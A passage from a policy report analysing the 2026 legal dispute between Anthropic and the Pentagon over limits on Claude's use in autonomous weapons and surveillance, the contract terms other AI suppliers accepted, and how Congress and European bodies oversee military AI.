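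Judge Rita Lin, who wrote that order, called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used the model. The company's commercial service can detect and block some harmful uses. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

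### What "any lawful use" changed

Under a usage policy, an officer with a new task for Claude had to check that both the law and the supplier allowed it. Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services removes the need for the supplier's permission. The contract then allows whatever the department's lawyers consider lawful unless a court disagrees, and courts rarely do so on military operations.

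The clause may not even require the department to follow its own directives, since they are not statutes. If a unit fielded an autonomous weapon without the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires, it would violate policy, but the department could still argue that its use of the weapon's AI model was a "lawful use".

### From negotiation to ultimatum

The Pentagon had not previously treated Anthropic's limits as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

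Lin's order draws on emails that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged with Emil Michael from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. His objections to its use in surveillance were legal as well as technical. Anthropic thought that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Michael asked the company to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

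Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He objected, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. He feared that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use.

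On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be buying under the Act a product it had deemed too risky to use.

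Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

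The war with Iran began the following day, with Claude reportedly still in use. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determinations, and that week the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. The law firm Jones Walker describes one statute as a narrow law for protecting the defense industrial base and the other as a provision that applies across federal procurement.

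| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security computer systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Emergency ruling | Suspended the measures (26 March) | Refused to suspend the label (8 April) |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic (27 August) | For the department, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
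| Reason for the government's action | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. She did not think a company openly insisting on its terms resembled the saboteur Congress had in mind. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, and its lawyers had backed away from his claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Lawfare reported that, at a hearing, the government's lawyer treated that ban as no longer part of the case.

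The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the September opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". He responded to its point about deployed models by considering the next version, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

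Lin and Katsas disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude once the military has installed it, but it decides how the next version behaves. A department that wants the newest models depends heavily on those decisions. The department tests each version before approving it, but tests can miss a rare refusal. Google and OpenAI have the same control over their models, which they also train to decline some requests. Katsas's reasoning therefore supports worrying about commercial models in general more than it supports singling out Anthropic.

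The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" implied deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to different threats.

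The judges drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same timeline. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only after the company refused the term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin noted that the contract limits had also existed for years without causing trouble, and that officials first raised a supply chain risk after the argument became public. Michael's memo mentions both the contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes the motives hard to separate. The burden of proof may have affected the outcome, because once Anthropic had made an initial case in California, the government had to show that it would have acted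 the same way without the speech.

The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling set aside the other label but did not require the department to buy anything. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case.

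### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", except that the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI also said it would run the models only on cloud servers and keep control of its safety software. The cloud condition may limit the models' use in autonomous weapons more than the agreement's wording does, because a drone could not use the model after losing its connection.

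After criticism, the two sides added a sentence to their contract in March under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including with personal data from commercial sellers. This looks stricter than existing law, since federal agencies have bought such data without warrants. If so, OpenAI obtained the kind of limit Anthropic had wanted. But the same sentence refers to existing laws, so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what those laws already ban. The word "intentionally" also excludes the accident Anthropic had warned about, in which a model gathers more than its user intended.

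Google has not published its agreement for classified work. The news site The Information reported in April that the agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, the parties do not intend the model for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" in February, and nobody has published any exceptions.

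### What happens to a clause when the directive changes

OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on the department's rules. Read literally, the clause may restrict very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, not human control. On a more generous reading, the clause lets the model direct an autonomous weapon only if the weapon satisfies the directive.

The drone in the earlier example, whose model finds and chooses fuel trucks to destroy, needs a senior review under the 2023 text. If a revised text exempted drones with warheads under five kilograms, and this drone's warhead weighed three, the exemption's effect would depend on how the contract describes the limit.

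| Contract term | Under the 2023 text | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | No contract limit, though policy requires a senior review | No contract limit, and policy requires no review |
| Use must follow department policy | Only after a senior review | No review needed |
| Use must follow the text of 25 January 2023 | Only after a senior review | Still only after a senior review |
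| No lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Still forbidden |

If the contract only refers to department policy, the supplier loses its protection the day the secretary signs the revision. Nobody has to reopen the contract, and the supplier may not find out, because the department does not have to publish the new text. A waiver from the deputy secretary could have the same effect for a single weapon without any revision.

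OpenAI says that its agreement fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. The published text gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A judge could therefore read "Department policy" as either the policy at signing or the policy as later revised. The difference matters in practice because a rewrite of the directive is pending.

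If the contract fixes the date of the policy it refers to, then once the department loosens that policy, the old text becomes an additional restriction that the supplier imposes on a lawful use. OpenAI would then be in much the same position as Anthropic, and a June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that want such limits. The clause would still give OpenAI a legal argument, but the company would have to be willing to lose the department as a customer to use it.

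### Whether suppliers should set limits

The government's case is partly about democracy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Suppliers also disagree with one another, and their policies can change with their commercial interests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty when the maker of a system they rely on reserves control over its lawful uses.

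These are good reasons why a company should not approve individual operations. If Anthropic did propose that officers call it during a crisis, the department was right to object. The same reasons are weaker against a limit that both sides know before they sign, because the department can still pursue the excluded purpose with another company's product. It bought from another company within hours, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

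The argument from democracy also rests on the assumption that elected officials have decided what to allow. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and Congress did not vote on the "any lawful use" clause, which came from a secretary's memo. Much of the "law" the clause refers to consists of interpretations and policies that the customer controls. The argument would be much stronger if Congress had debated these two uses and chosen to permit them.

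Anthropic's supporters, by contrast, argue that its limits mattered because the law left both uses open. The legal texts support this for autonomous weapons, which need a review at most. On surveillance, ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the D.C. Circuit that existing law is inadequate against AI tools applied to the government's huge collections of data. Officials can also stretch a statutory limit, as they did with their secret interpretation of "relevant" in the case of telephone records.

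But a limit can address a real gap and still achieve little. Anthropic's two limits did not cover the best-documented military use of Claude, which is summarising intelligence and flagging targets for people to approve. They would not have kept the model out of the planning for a strike like the one on the school in Minab. Since the company could not see the prompts, it would have learned of a violation only from a leak, a contractor or the department itself. The limits probably worked mainly through the department's lawyers, who would have had to advise against a use that broke the contract. That is a modest restraint, though the department clearly did not consider it trivial.

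The D.C. ruling further weakens supplier limits. A supplier's real power is to walk away or to train its next model differently, and the majority treated the latter as a national security risk. Trade associations told Lin their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. If the ruling stands, a company can probably keep a limit only as long as the secretary tolerates it.

### What the dispute shows about the law and about use

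The Pentagon could have had several reasons to fight over the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. It may have wanted to do those things. It may have objected on principle, since a concession to one supplier would encourage others to seek limits. It may also have worried that vague terms would block ordinary work. For example, an analyst who searches a large set of messages for a foreign spy will read some written by Americans, and a lawyer might wonder whether that counts as mass surveillance.

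The negotiations are better evidence of what the parties thought the law left unrestricted. Anthropic and the department spent three months trading drafts over Anthropic's limits, which they would have had little reason to do if a statute had clearly banned both uses. This supports what the directive and the surveillance statutes already suggest, but it cannot settle a legal question, because both sides could have misread the law. The courts did not settle it either, since they ruled on procurement, fair process and speech, and neither had to decide whether an autonomous weapon that ran on Claude would be lawful.

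The dispute is weak evidence of how the military used the model. Amodei wrote in his February statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But the company could not observe those operations, so its lack of objection does not show that they stayed within its limits. The risk scores that Claude Gov records for each prompt would be better evidence, but only the government could say what they contain.

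## How legislatures and other civilian bodies oversee military AI

The courts in Anthropic's cases did not settle what the armed forces may do with a model, so that question belongs mainly to Congress, which can pass statutes, control funding, demand reports, hold hearings and commission audits. Congress developed these tools for things like ships and missiles, each of which has a name, a line in the budget and a date when it enters service. But the military often buys a language model as a subscription, and users decide later what to use it for.

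### What each tool can do about ordinary software

A statute can forbid a use or require a review, and the secretary of defense cannot rewrite it as he can a directive. How much it covers depends on its definitions. A law on autonomous weapon systems would not cover GenAI.mil, even if an officer asked it for targets. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires it to both select and engage them. The bill's definition would therefore include a drone that only identifies targets. Its definitions also extend beyond weapons to a separate category, "covered artificial intelligence capability".

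Two other proposals also cover more than weapons. The U.S. Senate's *AI Risk Ledger NDAA Amendment* (2024), proposed for an earlier defense act, covered targeting systems and any decision-support system that aids them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) that covers any contract to provide, host or fine-tune an AI model for the department. Her bill would apply to a model from the day the department bought it, whatever people later used it for.

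Congress can use funding to control weapons more precisely than software. It can stop a missile by refusing to pay for it, but one software licence may serve both a finance office and a targeting cell, and cutting the money would take the model away from both. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also let the department pay for software at any stage of its life from whichever account normally funds the program. This would remove some pointless delays but would probably make spending on AI for targeting harder to find in the budget.

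Congress can also withhold money from officials. The Senate's bill for 2027, as listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), contains two limits on travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees both the Responsible AI staff and the Barrier Removal Board. Such limits last until officials meet set objectives, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Losing travel funds is a mild penalty, but it is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to prove how the forces used a model.

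Reporting duties work only if something triggers them. The Defense Department must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length. Another law requires yearly reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Neither duty produces information about Maven, which has never needed a senior review and so never needed a waiver.

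Hearings and letters can put officials on record only if the officials answer. When Senator Ruben Gallego spoke to NOTUS in June, Hegseth's office had not replied to the letter the senator had sent the week before about Directive 3000.09. The Government Accountability Office can read classified records that most legislators never see, but its audit of Responsible AI took two years and could only produce recommendations.

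### What the 2026 act required and whether the department complied

Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 by 312 votes to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate (Holland & Knight, 2025), and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. *The NDAA*, a commentary on AI in the defense acts (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counted nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many promote the adoption of AI, but two could affect how the military governs general-purpose models.

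Section 1533 created a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the team must also design a process for approving uses. The framework suits general-purpose AI because it applies to models whether or not they are part of a weapon. But Congress set no minimum scores and did not define the "use case-based risk" that determines how closely the team must examine a model.

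The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team. The framework is due a year later, and the department has until 1 January 2028, two years after the act became law, to assess its major AI systems. If the department replaced a model every month, it would go through about 24 versions before it had to assess one.

A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. GenAI.mil and Maven easily meet that threshold. A targeting tool used by 60 special operations analysts would not, although it might be far more dangerous than a chatbot used by thousands of clerks. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should ask how the department will assess systems below the threshold.

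Section 1535 created the AI Futures Steering Committee, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must write a policy on advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027 and must cover safeguards that keep appropriate decisions with humans. The act provides no staff or budget and requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee may meet just three or four times before it reports.

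The department had until 1 April 2026 to set up the steering committee, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed. The department may still have met the deadline, because the act does not require it to announce the committee to anyone. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. The act does require a briefing to the defense committees on the model assessment team within 30 days of each main milestone, so committee members, but not necessarily the public, should know whether the team started on time.

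The act also covers the intelligence agencies, which use many of the same models. According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires each agency to track the efficacy, safety and fairness of its AI. This duty applies whether or not a model is considered a weapon.

### What the Senate committee proposed for 2027

The dispute with Anthropic pushed Congress towards regulating military AI more directly. The Senate Armed Services Committee made its first attempt at rules on military AI in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 defense policy bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, as reported in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Liang traced the rules mainly to a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and partly to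 Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules.

The committee's text would require that people be able to supervise, intervene in and shut down the systems it covers. The systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Congress had already set a policy of human control over nuclear weapons in the 2025 act, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, which helped to draft the policy.

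The rule on target records could matter most. If it had applied to Maven before the strike on the school in Minab, investigators might have been able to see what the software showed the planners. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would have less effect, because the text defines the phrase in little more detail than Directive 3000.09 does. If the phrase became law, a defense secretary could not delete it but could still interpret it loosely.

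It is unclear whether these rules would cover general-purpose AI. The U.S. Senate's Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, requires a review of every "artificial intelligence capability" as well as every autonomous weapon, which seems broad enough to include Maven and even GenAI.mil. But its exceptions include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Read strictly, this exception would exclude much of the software that "capability" covers, and a department could use it to avoid reviewing Maven.

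The bill's two risk levels also fit targeting software badly. A weapon belongs in the higher level if its failure could seriously endanger people. Other AI belongs there if it uses certain protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the task it was bought for. A tool that flagged civilian houses would presumably belong in the higher level, but only because it failed at its task of finding military targets.

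Approvals under the Coons-Reed bill would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier released a new version every month and officials considered each one similar enough, a single approval could cover 36 versions. The bill requires the testing director to ensure that changes are tested, but the director's office faces heavy cuts. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out the reviews, whereas the directive requires three officials to approve. During a conflict, the under secretary could waive an updated legal review for more than a year.

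One exception would let the department use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the weapon had proved safer than supervised alternatives and no defense committee in Congress objected within 30 days. This would give legislators an unusually direct say over a single weapon. The committee veto may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot block executive decisions by its own vote, and a committee has an even weaker claim to that power.

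### How the House text differed

The House text leaves far more to the Pentagon, but its scope is clearer. Section 1513 of the House committee's May draft would give the department a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Its examples are target development and engagement recommendations. That description clearly covers Maven, but it might not cover an office chatbot that an analyst used to suggest targets, since nobody intended the chatbot for that purpose.

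The House draft would require the updated policy to cover testing, human intervention, records and periodic review, but it does not specify what the policy must require in each area. It repeatedly requires rules to be "appropriate" or "operationally responsive". The department would not have to suspend any current program while it writes the rules. A later House version, which Basumallik and colleagues describe, added procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing force, which would address a problem that Minab exposed.

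The House draft is stronger on accidents. Its reporting program would cover any AI system in the department, including cases where a system operated outside its legal limits but caused no harm. It would protect people from retaliation if they reported a problem in good faith. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that it had fixed the fault before anyone used the system again.

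Another section would write Hegseth's target into law by making it an objective to deploy AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The department would have to keep a register of versions and follow existing rules on testing. It would also have to report each year on how quickly it deployed models, but not on their error rates.

| Subject | Senate committee text | House text |
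|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment, as a legal duty | The department writes the rules and identifies who is responsible |
| Stopping a system | Operators must be able to intervene | The department sets requirements for intervention |
| Target records | Data and logic behind target selection | The department sets requirements for records |
| Accidents | Repository of failures and near misses | Reporting program for all AI, with protection for those who report |
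| Nuclear launch | AI may not make the decision | No ban in the draft's AI sections |
| Tools that suggest targets | Unclear, because of the exception for non-weapons | Covered, if intended for that purpose |

Combining the House scope with the Senate duties would be better than either version alone, because the rules would then cover Maven and impose some substantive requirements.

### The negotiated text of December 2026

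The House passed its bill on 22 July, but the Senate never passed its own. A motion to begin debating the Senate bill received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Leaders of the two armed services committees therefore negotiated a compromise from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise on 8 December.

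In the title on research and testing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows what survived from each side:

- Section 217 keeps the House's register of test facilities, which could help testers of general-purpose AI find somewhere to work.
- Section 218 keeps a Senate provision on alternative ways to test new programs.
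- Section 212 concerns deputies for the testing director and the availability of the office's annual reports.
- Section 226 sets autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, so it concerns platforms more than models.
- Section 234 creates a pilot program on automated data security for AI systems, which could include general-purpose ones.

That title no longer contains the Senate's two limits on the under secretary's travel money, and none of its sections sets a rule for models that suggest targets. The committees had put their main AI rules in other parts of their bills. It is not yet confirmed whether the rules on human judgment, target records, incidents and nuclear launch survived, so the committee texts can't be taken as a guide to the final law.

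The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported on the compromise. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests that some points were still open. Both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it. If the chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

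### Civilian AI rules and the military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much broader than AI legislation in the United States, but it does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the Act's preamble, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and a civilian system falls outside the Act when an army uses it for a military purpose, even if the army has not modified it.

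Suppose the French army used a model from Mistral, a French developer, to rank targets. The EU AI Act would not restrict that use. Mistral would still have to document the model and, if it were powerful enough, assess and reduce serious risks, because it also sells the model to the public. The army would benefit from that work, but the work would not include testing the model on targets. A company that built a system only for the army would have none of these duties for that system.

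The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024, but the convention excludes "matters relating to national defence". This exclusion may be broader than the EU's, since it could cover a defence ministry's recruitment software as well as its targeting tools. Both exclusions leave military AI without the inspectors and fines that Europe has created for civilian AI, though the law of armed conflict and human rights law still apply.

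The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not appear to fill this gap either. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those commitments cover how the companies control their own work, and none limits what the armed forces do with a finished model. An auditor might still help the military by finding a fault in a model before the Pentagon installed it.

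### Inquiries in the British Parliament

The British Parliament has no yearly defence act that it could add AI rules to, so it relies more on committee inquiries. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, and to give Parliament a larger role. The government replied in early 2024 that it did not intend to adopt a definition. The Lords had set up the committee only for that inquiry, so it no longer existed to follow up on the reply.

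In a January 2025 report, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the Ministry of Defence to adopt AI faster and to recruit more people who understood it. Such inquiries have produced useful public evidence about British policy. Ministers have to reply to the reports but can reject their recommendations.

### Why oversight falls behind

Secrecy limits what legislators can do with information, even when the law entitles them to it. Members of an armed services committee may learn in a classified briefing that a model has misidentified targets, but they cannot tell voters or ask an outside engineer whether the explanation they were given makes sense. Unclassified notices, such as those the 2026 act requires for waivers, help. The Senate committee's 2027 bill calls for a report on how the Pentagon is carrying out its instruction on civilian harm, which could reveal problems with targeting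 software without describing the software.

Congress has little technical expertise of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over part of that work, but it serves every committee on every subject. A few more specialists might have caught the contradictory exceptions in the Coons-Reed bill.

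The yearly defense act is quick for legislation, but AI changes faster. The House would allow a year for a new policy, and the 2026 act allows two years for the first assessments. Congress can ask for briefings in the meantime. But Field reports that legislators already worry the Pentagon has failed to use the flexibility they gave it in recent years, so more flexible deadlines may not speed up the work.

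Party control affects how aggressively Congress oversees military AI. Republicans held both chambers throughout 2026. According to *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the House bill, the bill would advance dozens of the president's executive orders. A committee with that aim has little reason to demand documents that might embarrass him. But party loyalty is not the only factor, since Senate Republicans accepted the Coons-Reed text, and Republicans have joined Democrats in seeking a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons and a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills.

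### What to put in statute and what to leave to the military

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that anyone who creates a policy on AI will find that "six months later it's outdated". He added that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries develop. His remarks support leaving technical detail to people who can change it quickly, though he did not reject legislation.

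The Coons-Reed bill copies the "state transition matrix" from Directive 3000.09. This testing method suits an air-defence gun but not a language model. The secretary could replace it in a directive within weeks, but if it were in a statute, testers might have to keep producing a useless document until Congress changed the law.

Other rules do not depend on how the technology works. The Office of Senator Slotkin's summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) argues that humans should keep making some command decisions regardless of AI's merits. Her bill would ban three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to a duty to keep target records or to name the officer who approved a strike. The Pentagon could meet those duties with any model, and a future secretary could not drop them by memo. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense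 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) supports putting safeguards in the 2027 act. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find that they leave important gaps in civilian protection.

Congress could legislate on who decides, what records they keep and what they must report, and let the Defense Department choose its test methods. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. Expiration would work well for rules on test methods but would be risky for a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which could lapse because the two parties failed to agree on a defense bill in time.
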